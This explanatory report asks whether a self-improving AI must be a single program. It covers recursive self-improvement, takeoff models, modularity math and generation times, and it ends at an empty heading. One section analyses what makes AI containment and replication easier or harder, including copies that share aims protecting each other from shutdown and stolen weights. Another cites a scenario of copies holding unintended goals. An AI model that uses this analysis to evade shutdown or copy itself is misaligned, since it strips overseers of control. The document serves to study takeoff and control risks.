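# Must a self-improving AI be a single program? Modularity, takeoff and control

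## What "a single program" can mean, and who assumes it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improved AI is better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in AI ability that this process might cause. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people who expect one disagree about how long it would last and where it would happen. A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world combined, and global if AI ability rises across many companies and countries at once. The outcome is popularly called the singularity. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) describes it as a break in human history after which people's fate depends mostly on their dealings with artificial agents.

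Popular accounts of self-improving AI usually describe one large program that rewrites its own code, becomes smarter, copies itself onto other machines and escapes. The AI systems of 2026 are not much like this. They consist of many parts, run as many copies at once, and depend on companies full of people. Whether the difference matters depends on what "single" means, because the word covers several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

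### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He held that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he offered a theory of how the brain works because he thought the designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under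 control. Many quotations omit this condition, but it appears in an excerpt on the reading site Bookmate.

Good's definition requires superiority at everything, but his argument needs only skill at designing machines. A system that designed AI brilliantly and could do nothing else would start the same sequence. The argument also has a gap, since one good redesign does not guarantee a long series of them. Thorstad argues that in most fields ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law (the doubling of chip capacity about every two years) only by using far more labour and capital. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion, but it concerns growth rates and applies equally whether the AI is one program or ten thousand.

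Good wrote of a machine that designs other machines, and his reasoning doesn't require a program that edits itself. He thought the first such machine would probably "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. In a line that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he also judged it "fairly probable" that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. In current terms, Good was describing successors, which are newly trained models that replace the ones that helped to build them.

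Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sets Good's passage beside two others from the same period. John von Neumann imagined automata that each produce other automata more complex than themselves, which is again a succession of machines. Marvin Minsky wrote of a machine that "improves both itself and its model of itself". Only Minsky's version resembles the film plot, and it seems to be the one people remember.

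### Five questions

A thing is monolithic if its makers built it as one piece. For a self-improving AI, "one piece" could mean at least five things.

*Is the code one piece?* Programmers can write software as a single tangle or divide it into modules. They can change or replace a module with little effect on the other parts, because it exchanges information with them only in a fixed form, called an interface. Coupling is the degree to which changing one part forces changes in others. Software can have many parts and still not be modular if those parts are tightly coupled. A mechanical watch, for example, has a hundred parts, but a watchmaker who changes the size of one gear also has to change the gears next to it.

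*Is the learned ability in one set of weights?* Weights are the learned numbers that hold most of a neural network's ability, and developers store them as a file. Ordinary programs have no equivalent, so writers before large neural networks mostly did not separate this question from the one about code.

"A single program" can mean a program that runs in one place. A weights file can run on one machine or on thousands. Each running instance is a copy, and copies can work at the same time on different tasks, in different buildings, for different customers.

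*Does it work without outside suppliers, tools and people?* A self-sufficient system would make its own chips, generate its own power, gather its own data and plan its own research. Other systems depend on outside inputs to varying degrees.

"A single program" can mean a system that acts on one set of goals. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Several agents may share a goal, pursue separate goals, or work against each other. One agent may also behave as though it had different goals on different days.

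The rest of this report specifies whether each claim that an AI is or is not monolithic is about its code, weights, location, self-sufficiency or goals.

A system can be single in some of these five senses but not others. A computer worm is one short piece of code that runs in a hundred thousand places. A hermit lives in one place with one set of goals and is nearly self-sufficient, while an office worker with equally settled goals would be in trouble within a week if the shops closed. An army may have one set of goals, but it has nothing else in common with a monolith. So someone who shows that an AI system has many components has described its code but hasn't yet shown whether the system is easy to stop.

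### The parts of a frontier AI system

When someone asks a leading AI system of 2026 to find and fix a fault in a large piece of software, the request goes to a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a work loop. The scaffold assembles a text containing the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and passes it to the model. Serving software, a separate layer, has already loaded the model's weights onto a group of specialised chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, more than one chip can hold, so even one copy of a model this large occupies several chips.

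The model produces text, some of which may be a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The tools (a web browser, a search engine, a place to execute code) are mostly programs that existed before the model did, and other companies run some of them. Memory, meaning notes kept from one session to the next, usually sits in files or databases outside the weights. In most deployments the weights do not change while the system runs.

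Changing the weights requires other parts. The training pipeline is the software that produces weights from data. It trains a network on a large body of text and other material, trains it further on tasks where success can be measured, and tests the result. The data come from the web, paid specialists and, increasingly, other models. The pipeline runs in data centres, which need chips, electricity, cooling and fast networks. Staff choose which experiments get computing time, diagnose failures, buy the hardware and decide what to release.

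| Question | A frontier AI system in 2026 | What complicates the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code one piece? | No. Scaffold, serving software, tools and training pipeline are separate programs. | Most of the ability is in the weights and not in any of this code. |
| Is the learned ability in one set of weights? | Largely. One big model does most of the difficult work. | Products often add smaller models, for cheap requests or for screening inputs and outputs. |
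| Does it run in one place? | No. Many copies run at once, often in several data centres. | A developer that keeps its weights private can still confine every copy to machines it has chosen. |
| Does it work without outside suppliers, tools and people? | No. It needs chips, power, data, outside software and staff. | AI does a growing share of the engineering, so the dependence on staff is changing fastest. |
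| Does it act on one set of goals? | Unclear. All copies have the same training, but they receive different instructions. | Shared training might give copies common aims that no user asked for. |

Only the row about weights comes close to a yes. An engineer can swap one scaffold for another in an afternoon, since scaffold and model exchange little except text. The weights have no comparable internal interface, and an adjustment that improves one skill can disturb others. A current system is thus a loose collection of programs around a set of weights with few visible divisions, and whether it counts as "a single program" depends on whether the term refers to the whole collection or just the weights.

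### Who needs what to be single

Critics of the intelligence explosion often target the idea of a lone machine. Researchers at Google, for instance, recently argued against the idea of a "single, titanic mind". This raises the question of who defends that idea.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues strongly against a monolithic design for AI, although he has advocated a fast and local takeoff for longer than almost anyone. He used the term seed AI for a system "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", but wrote that a real AI is "not a computer program any more than a human is a ...". He called intelligence "a supersystem composed of many mutually interdependent subsystems", and blamed much of AI's record of failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain the mind. His own design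 has five levels of organisation: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

This does not make him a supporter of modularity, because the important word in his definition is "interdependent". He pointed out that removing a person's heart does not leave a slightly less efficient person. He also used a toy calculation about the eye to show that interdependent parts have to arrive together. If building an eye took five independent genes, for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each occurred in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye.

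Yudkowsky thought evolution handles such dependence badly. The genetic code uses 64 codons (three-letter units of DNA) to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution has never put the spare codons to new use, because reassigning one would break nearly everything built on the old code unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A designer with foresight can make many changes at once. Yudkowsky's seed AI has many tightly coupled parts, and he expected much of its advantage over evolved minds to come from the ability to rework those parts together.

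Yudkowsky also expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself and to begin by improving those, using simple measures supplied by its programmers, rather than rewriting itself wholesale. Each time it improved a component, it would become a partial cause of that component, so a later gain in its intelligence might let it improve the component again. While only a few components were in this state, the second-round gains would be small compared with the programmers' own work. He distinguished stages by who does the improving. At one stage, the AI can improve a handful of components without noticeably speeding up the project. At a later stage, it does a significant share of the work, but human creativity still drives nearly all the progress. Later still, it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who remain better at making them.

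He did require a single loop, in which the gains act directly on whatever makes the gains. He called this strong self-improvement and contrasted it with the weak self-improvement of human culture, where knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating rate while the brains producing it have stayed roughly constant. That condition doesn't limit the number of programs involved. A laboratory in which each model does much of the work of building its successor could satisfy it, provided that the models' contribution is what drives the progress.

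In one passage, Yudkowsky does lean towards one big mind. He suggested that AIs could share thoughts, memories and skills directly, so the line between group and individual might be a quirk of humans. People solve hard problems in teams because nobody can build one big human. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, he wrote, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, so a better brain can matter more than additional brains. He thought it possible that no project would ever choose to split its hardware among more than one AI. So far, developers have instead run great numbers of copies at once, though whether a thousand copies of the same weights are a thousand AIs or one is the kind of question he expected to become less clear-cut. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats locality as a separate issue, in a section on local versus distributed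 explosions.

The single-program picture fits the literature on self-improving software better. Yampolskiy grades such software by what it changes. Self-modifying code, such as a virus that disguises itself, changes its appearance but not its method. Self-improving code tunes itself, but the gains soon run out. His example is a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a 20 per cent gain, the second 3 per cent, and a few passes later nothing. Recursive self-improvement, the top grade, repeatedly replaces the method, and each version is better than the last at producing the next. Buying more memory does not qualify, though inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

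Even here, the idea of a single program becomes unclear. Yampolskiy asked what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if each generation replaces most of the source code. He proposed reading the process as one system creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Besides the direct form of self-improvement, in which the system makes every change itself, he allowed for an indirect form, in which humans and AI improve AI together. The AI laboratories of 2026 are clearly using the indirect form.

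Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide public, drew the curve that many readers remember. It plots the ability of one "system" as it passes human level, then the level of all civilisation, then goes far beyond. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the underlying equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

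Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

Thorstad reports the figures from Bostrom's worked example: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. It is worth seeing where such numbers can come from, because the calculation bears on self-sufficiency. Let *I* stand for the system's intelligence, starting at 1. Suppose that outsiders apply a constant effort *c*, that the system adds an effort of its own equal to *cI*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Then

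d*I*/d*t* = *c*(1 + *I*)*I*

Choose *c* so that the outsiders alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which makes *c* equal to ln 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.0385 a month. The solution is ln(2*I*/(1 + *I*)) = *ct*, and it reproduces all three of Bostrom's figures. Now remove the outsiders, so that the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*². The curve has the same explosive shape but takes about 26 months to reach infinity instead of 18. So the explosion in this model does not need a self-sufficient system, and outside help actually brings it forward. It needs the system's own contribution to grow with its ability. (It also needs recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises, which Thorstad thinks the historical evidence contradicts.)

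The equation also doesn't specify what the system is. *I* is one number, and it could describe a program, a company or a country's whole AI industry. Bostrom's term "crossover", the point after which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement, can be applied just as broadly. The reading group's guide applies it to Google as a whole. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the company makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is weak because nearly everything else that Google's employees depend on comes from outside it. A company could get nearer to crossover, without any program rewriting itself, by supplying most of what its own staff needed, from meals and transport to help with thinking.

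Bostrom also described a form of superintelligence that is not one mind. *Superintelligence 5*, the same group's guide to the preceding chapter, lists three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. It does best on problems that divide into pieces, and communication between its members adds overhead. Companies already show both the strengths and the limits of this form. A large retailer can plan its defences against shoplifting better than any one person could, but when someone takes a packet of gum, one employee responds at one employee's speed. Bostrom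 held that each form could eventually build the others. He also noted that makers could duplicate a digital mind at will, and that the duplicates could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates.

Bostrom's most alarming conclusions do require a singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a population that had converged on the same values. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals. It requires unity of goals at the top only in the thin sense that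 one decision settles matters there, and it leaves the rest of the five questions open.

Bostrom's later work connects these ideas in a chain, which Thorstad lays out. A fast or moderate takeoff makes it likely that one project gains a decisive lead; the superintelligence that the project has built can then form a singleton; and the future depends on that superintelligence's goals. None of these steps is about whether its code is a single program. The single thing in the first step is a project, meaning a company or state programme with its staff and machines, compared with all its rivals, while in the last step it is a set of goals. (The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could match the rest of the world so quickly.) *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, shows this difference by separating the power to seize resources from the thesis that a system's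 abilities do not determine its final goals.

Most recent scenarios still include a takeoff but no longer assume a lone program. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its latest model as a research workforce, and the copies help to build the next model. The copies in each generation share one set of weights and belong to one company, but they run in more than one place, and the company buys its chips as other companies do. Much of the plot depends on whether the copies share aims that their owners did not intend.

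### What containment, replication and speed each require

The three fears in the popular picture rest on different answers to the five questions.

Containment depends first on where the system runs. If one operator controls the machines running every copy, that operator can in principle cut the network or switch off the power, and each further location makes this harder. Containment depends next on self-sufficiency, since other people can withhold electricity, paid accounts and replacement chips from a system that needs them. Shared goals also matter, because copies with a common aim might protect each other when someone shuts one down, whereas copies that pursue unrelated tasks have no particular reason to. Whether the system is a single program matters least here. Fifty loosely connected programs that share an aim and run in twenty countries are harder to contain than one enormous program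 at a single site.

How easily an AI system could copy itself depends on whether its ability sits in one set of weights and on what else it needs to run. A computer worm is a small file that can run on any ordinary computer. An AI system contained in one set of weights is easier to copy in that there is a specific file to take, but the weights are useless without suitable chips and serving software at the destination, and may be much less useful without the system's scaffold and tools. If the ability were instead spread across many services with different owners, no single theft would capture it. The system's goals have little bearing on whether it could copy itself, though they determine whether it would try.

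The code and the weights do matter for the speed of self-improvement, as does self-sufficiency. The generation time is the time needed to complete one improvement loop, and any slow input from outside, such as a chip delivery or a committee's approval, can lengthen it however quickly the AI thinks. Within the system, the pace depends on how much has to change at each step, which is determined by the links between its parts rather than by the number of places it runs in or the unity of its goals. A part with a clean interface can improve on its own schedule, while a change to a tightly coupled part requires changes to its neighbours and new tests of the whole system.

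## How the links between parts set the speed of improvement

A few simple models quantify how much harder a system is to improve when its parts are coupled. The oldest is a story about watches by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each and whose customers kept phoning. Tempus built each watch as a single assembly, which fell to pieces if he put it down unfinished to answer the phone. Hora made stable assemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger assembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stopped to answer the phone, he lost only the assembly he was working on, so he prospered while Tempus lost his shop.

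To work out the size of the difference, let *p* be the chance that a call interrupts the adding of any one part, and let *S*ₖ be the average number of steps it takes to finish an assembly of *k* parts. The watchmaker first has to reach *k* − 1 parts, which takes *S*ₖ₋₁ steps, and then has to try one more step. With probability *p* that step fails and he starts again from nothing. So

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *pS*ₖ

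An assembly of no parts takes no steps, and the solution for *n* parts is

*S*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) ÷ *p*

If one step in a hundred fails, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to make a watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, and a watch takes 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). He therefore needs about 1,170 steps per watch, which makes him nearly 2,000 times as fast as Tempus.

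Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. He combined three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption and needs some 20,000 times as many attempts to finish an assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, written for an MIT course, traced the mistake to the second ratio, which should have counted the work lost per finished assembly rather than per interruption. Saltzer gives the corrected figure as 1,973 and observes that Simon's intuition was good even though his calculation was wrong.

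The advantage depends heavily on how often steps fail.

| Chance that a step fails | Steps for one run of 1,000 parts | Steps for 111 assemblies of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

With no interruptions, Tempus is faster because Hora has 110 extra joins to make. Tempus keeps his lead until the failure rate reaches about one step in 5,000. In this model, modularity adds a small, fixed amount of work but saves far more when failures are common and each one destroys a lot of work.

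An AI system halfway through rewriting part of itself could save its work, deal with an interruption and carry on, which Tempus could not do with his watches. But saving is not much use if nobody can tell whether the half-finished work is any good, and Simon had another example that fits this problem better. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations will have to try fifty billion billion of them on average. If the safe is faulty, so that each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he will need only about 500 tries, because he can test each dial separately even though there are as many dials as before.

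In a written discussion in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to become superintelligent if it had access to its own source code and could try out changes on branches of itself. He was less sure about AIs below that level. But he added that self-improvement might be easier for an AI whose components were more modular than a human's and easier to test locally, and that he could imagine a takeoff starting from something in some sense less intelligent than a person. He offered this only as a possibility and gave no calculation. Simon's safe shows why it could be true. The burglar with the faulty safe doesn't need to be clever, because the clicks let him succeed by patient search.

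Few real systems divide into independent parts as neatly as the safe. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak compared with the links inside them, but still strong enough to matter. He described a building whose thick-walled rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours each room will have evened out inside, but the rooms will still differ from each other. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the averages of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slow changes.

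The scaffold and the model in a frontier AI system have roughly this relationship. An engineer can spend weeks tuning the scaffold while treating the model as fixed, though a new model will eventually make some of that tuning pointless.

### How far each change spreads

The usual trouble in developing a technology is that improving one part makes another worse. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this as trial and error on a product with *n* parts. The product's cost is the sum of its parts' costs. McNerney and colleagues note that any other performance measure that adds up across parts would also work. A change to one part affects *d* parts, including the changed part.

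In each attempt at innovation in the model, the innovator picks a part at random, finds the *d* parts that a change to it would affect, and draws a new random cost for each of them. The innovator keeps the change only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

Improvement gets harder as *d* grows because all *d* draws have to turn out well together. Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each part's cost is already down to 0.1. When *d* is 1, one attempt in ten finds an improvement. When *d* is 3, the three new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. When *d* is 10, the ten new costs have to add up to less than 1, which happens once in 3.6 million attempts.

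From this McNerney and colleagues derived that, in the long run, cost falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *t* is the number of attempts and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If all costs are equally likely, *γ* is 1, and higher values mean that good draws are rarer. With *γ* at 1 the formula gives these results:

| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Cost after 1,000 attempts | Total attempts needed to halve the cost again |
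|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 of the original | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 1/10 | 8 times as many |
| 10 | about 1/2 | 1,024 times as many |

The middle column leaves out a constant that depends on *n* and *d* and affects how soon the decline sets in, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting any one of them. The last column doesn't depend on that constant. In industry, unit cost commonly falls by about 20 per cent each time total production doubles, which corresponds to *γd* = 3.

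The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. If each change affects the same number of parts, a design with 10,000 parts eventually improves at the same rate as a design with ten, although the larger design takes longer to reach that rate. The number of components in an AI system is therefore a poor guide to how fast it could improve, and the number of other components that a typical change affects is a better one.

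In real designs, some changes affect more parts than others. A part can improve when the innovator changes it directly or changes another part that affects it. The easiest of these routes determines how fast the part improves in the long run, and the slowest part determines how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which the easiest way to improve one part involved changing four parts at once, while every other part could be improved by changing two or fewer. The cost of the other six parts fell until the seventh accounted for most of the total. Total cost then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the seventh part improved. Designs with several equally bad bottlenecks improved more smoothly.

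The innovator in this model picks changes at random, remembers nothing and does not analyse why two parts interfere with each other. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. This matters for self-improving AI because the better a designer can predict the side effects of a change, the less coupling slows improvement. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could rework many interdependent parts together, which amounts to claiming that it would be very good at such predictions.

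There is some evidence that coupling slows the improvement of real technologies. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared 27 technologies whose performance had been improving by 3 to 65 per cent a year. Engineers have published maps of which part affects which for only a handful of products, so Basnet and Magee used patents instead. In about 100 highly cited patents for each technology, they counted six words that inventors use when one part causes trouble for another (forms of "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome"). Aircraft patents contained the most of these words and CT scanner patents the fewest.

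Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the reciprocal of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but the measure is crude. Inventors can write "overcome" about problems unrelated to coupling, and slow progress could itself lead to more of these words, because a field that has been stuck for a long time may have more known problems to write about.

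Basnet and Magee also draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument about why computer chips divide into modules much more easily than machinery does. Chips process information at very low power, and their designers can electrically isolate the components from one another. High-power machines need closely matched parts, and their designers must spend much of their effort controlling the side effects of high power. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one part several jobs, which adds more coupling. By this reasoning, the code of an AI system should divide well into modules. The weights are also information, but nobody designed them as separate parts.

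### Speeding up one part

Suppose that an AI system does have clean divisions and that one of its parts improves enormously. The effect on the whole depends on how much of the total time that part was taking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, and it now goes by the name of Amdahl's law. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

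1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If writing code fills 60 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 40 + 6 = 46 per cent of its former time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. The other work then fills 87 per cent of the schedule, up from 40 per cent, and further effort to speed up the coding is mostly wasted. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast as it did originally.

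The law assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but researchers can change the list. When code becomes easier to write, they may write more of it to avoid slower work, for instance by building a simulation that replaces a slow experiment. This raises the limit on the overall speedup but doesn't remove it. Good interfaces don't remove it either, but they make it easier to replace whichever part is now the slowest.

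### Generation time

In recursive self-improvement, a system goes through the same loop many times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in August, examines how the time each loop takes, called the generation time, affects the shape of the growth curve.

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, so that every gain feeds back at once. They often take the form

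d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's ability. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite at a definite date, as it does after 18 months in Bostrom's worked example. The paper calls this singular growth. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite, and treats the date as a sign that the model must stop applying at some earlier point. The question is whether real improvement could follow such a curve for a while.

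Real feedback arrives in steps. If someone puts a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the howl builds up in jumps of that length. The jumps in AI development are much longer, since designing and training a successor can take months. If *A*ₙ is ability after *n* trips round the loop, then

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

If every trip takes the same time, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite, however fast *f* grows. If each trip adds *A*², for example, ability reaches infinity in a finite time in the continuous version of the model but not in the stepwise version, though it still grows much faster than exponentially there.

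A stepwise process produces singular growth only if its trips get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th trip. The paper proves that growth is singular exactly when the sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite, which it calls the Zeno condition, and *A*ₙ rises without limit. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets the Zeno condition. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Trips that shorten as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not meet the condition, because their sum grows without limit.

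The requirement on ability is surprisingly weak. Gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on are enough, since they too add up without limit. But even large gains on every trip cannot make up for trips that don't shorten fast enough. Ability could therefore grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on for ever without a singularity, though an observer might well conclude that one was coming.

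It seems very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and the paper's forecast follows from that. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first trip takes six months, each later trip is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and every trip multiplies ability by 1.2. If the shortening never stopped, infinitely many trips would fit into five years, and ability would become infinite. If no trip can take less than a month, the shortening stops after 17 trips, a little over four years in. By then growth has risen from about 44 per cent a year to about ninefold a year, and it stays there. At five years, ability is about 140 times its starting level.

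The paper does not present this result as reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no acceleration afterwards, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. The paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Parts with different cycle times

An AI system contains several improvement loops. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* gives the same order, with the shortest delays for software improvements and the longest for chip production improvements, because those require new factories.

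How fast the whole system improves depends on how tightly its parts are coupled. A developer might, for illustration, be able to revise its scaffold every day, its model every four months and its chips every two years. If the parts were so tightly coupled that changing one meant rebuilding them all, the developer would get one new version of everything every two years. With clean interfaces between the parts, it could make 730 revisions to the scaffold and six new models in the same period.

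Those 730 revisions add less than their number suggests, because their returns diminish until a new model arrives. Suppose that the best possible scaffold would make the current model twice as useful as it is with the present scaffold, and that each day's work closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap. After four months, the daily loop has closed 70 per cent of the gap, and the system is 1.7 times as useful as when it started. Without a new model, another eight months of daily revisions would raise that only to 1.97, and further revisions could never raise it above 2. A new model raises the limit, which gives the scaffold loop a new gap to close.

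The paper predicts that short loops will stop producing gains for the same reason. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may make some progress, but it seems very unlikely to take off while its weights stay the same. As with the temperatures in Simon's building, the fast-changing scaffold soon settles into the best arrangement its surroundings allow, and after that it can change only when the slower-changing weights do.

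### What fixed interfaces prevent

A programmer can replace a module freely as long as its interface stays the same, but a fixed interface rules out any improvement that would require changing it. For example, some tasks might go better if a model could pass its scaffold part of its internal numerical state as well as text, but the people who maintain the scaffold and the people who train the model would have to make that change together. The genetic code, with the spare codons that Yudkowsky described, is another interface that can't be improved by changing only one side.

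Saltzer noticed that Simon's paper contains no arguments against building hierarchical systems, and he listed several for his students. A hierarchy may need more components, it may exclude a function that turns out to be necessary, and it can be hard to adapt to new circumstances. The designer also has to find the right division among thousands that look equally plausible but are wrong. Saltzer stressed that Simon was explaining which complex systems survive, not advising engineers to start with a hierarchy.

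AI developers have often divided systems in the wrong places. For decades, engineers built speech recognisers as a chain of parts. One part turned sound into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), a dictionary matched phonemes to words, and another part estimated which sequences of words were likely. The design was modular, like Hora's watches, so specialists could improve each part separately. During the 2010s, developers increasingly replaced the chain with a single neural network that learned to turn recordings directly into text. This method, called end-to-end training, adjusts every stage together according to the final result. Machine translation went through a similar change.

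In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a broader conclusion from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods of search and learning overtook those programs by using more computing power. Sutton criticized built-in human knowledge of every kind. Dividing a system into modules is a clear case of it, because whoever draws the boundaries has to decide in advance what the parts of the problem are.

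End-to-end training also undermines part of the argument from coupling. A large network has billions of weights, and changing any of them can affect what the others should be. Such a network would hardly improve through the trial and error in the model of McNerney and colleagues. But the standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the final result, given the current values of the others. This provides much of the benefit of local tests without any modules, as if every dial on Simon's safe gave a faint click even though none were independent of the others.

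However, it provides this only for the weights. Nobody can calculate a gradient for the decision to buy different chips, rewrite the training software or collect another kind of data. Developers still make those choices largely by trial and error, so coupling between the parts again makes improvement harder. End-to-end systems are also slow to revise. After changing the architecture or the main training data, the developer may have to train the whole network again, which takes months for the largest models.

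### Short loops or large gains

A designer who divides a system into modules is therefore often choosing shorter loops with smaller gains. One way to compare the options is by doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain per loop. Suppose an end-to-end system takes six months to rebuild and each rebuild makes it 1.6 times as capable. Its ability doubles about every 9 months. A modular system that improves by 5 per cent a month doubles its ability every 14 months and falls behind. At 10 per cent a month, it would double in a little over 7 months and pull ahead. The theory does not determine which case is closer to the truth for AI, and the answer could change over time, since monthly gains will shrink as each module approaches the best that its interfaces allow.

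Modularity can speed up self-modification, and it helps most when changes often fail and each part has its own reliable test. It helps little if dividing the system can't shorten the slowest step, such as a long training run or the construction of a chip factory. It can do harm if the best remaining improvements require changes across the interfaces between parts.

The value of modular design also depends on how capable the AI is. An AI that understands its own workings poorly has to search by trial and error, and it might make steady progress if its parts are separate and separately tested, but none otherwise. An AI that could predict the effects of a thousand simultaneous changes would need that separation much less, and might do better without the interfaces its makers gave it. If so, modular design would speed up recursive self-improvement most in its early stages, while people are still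 doing much of the work.

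## What current AI systems change in themselves, part by part

In popular accounts, a self-improving program can rewrite any part of itself, unconstrained by fixed interfaces or module boundaries. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out how such a program could operate. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, and later researchers have used the name for systems that change much less of themselves.

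### A program that may rewrite everything

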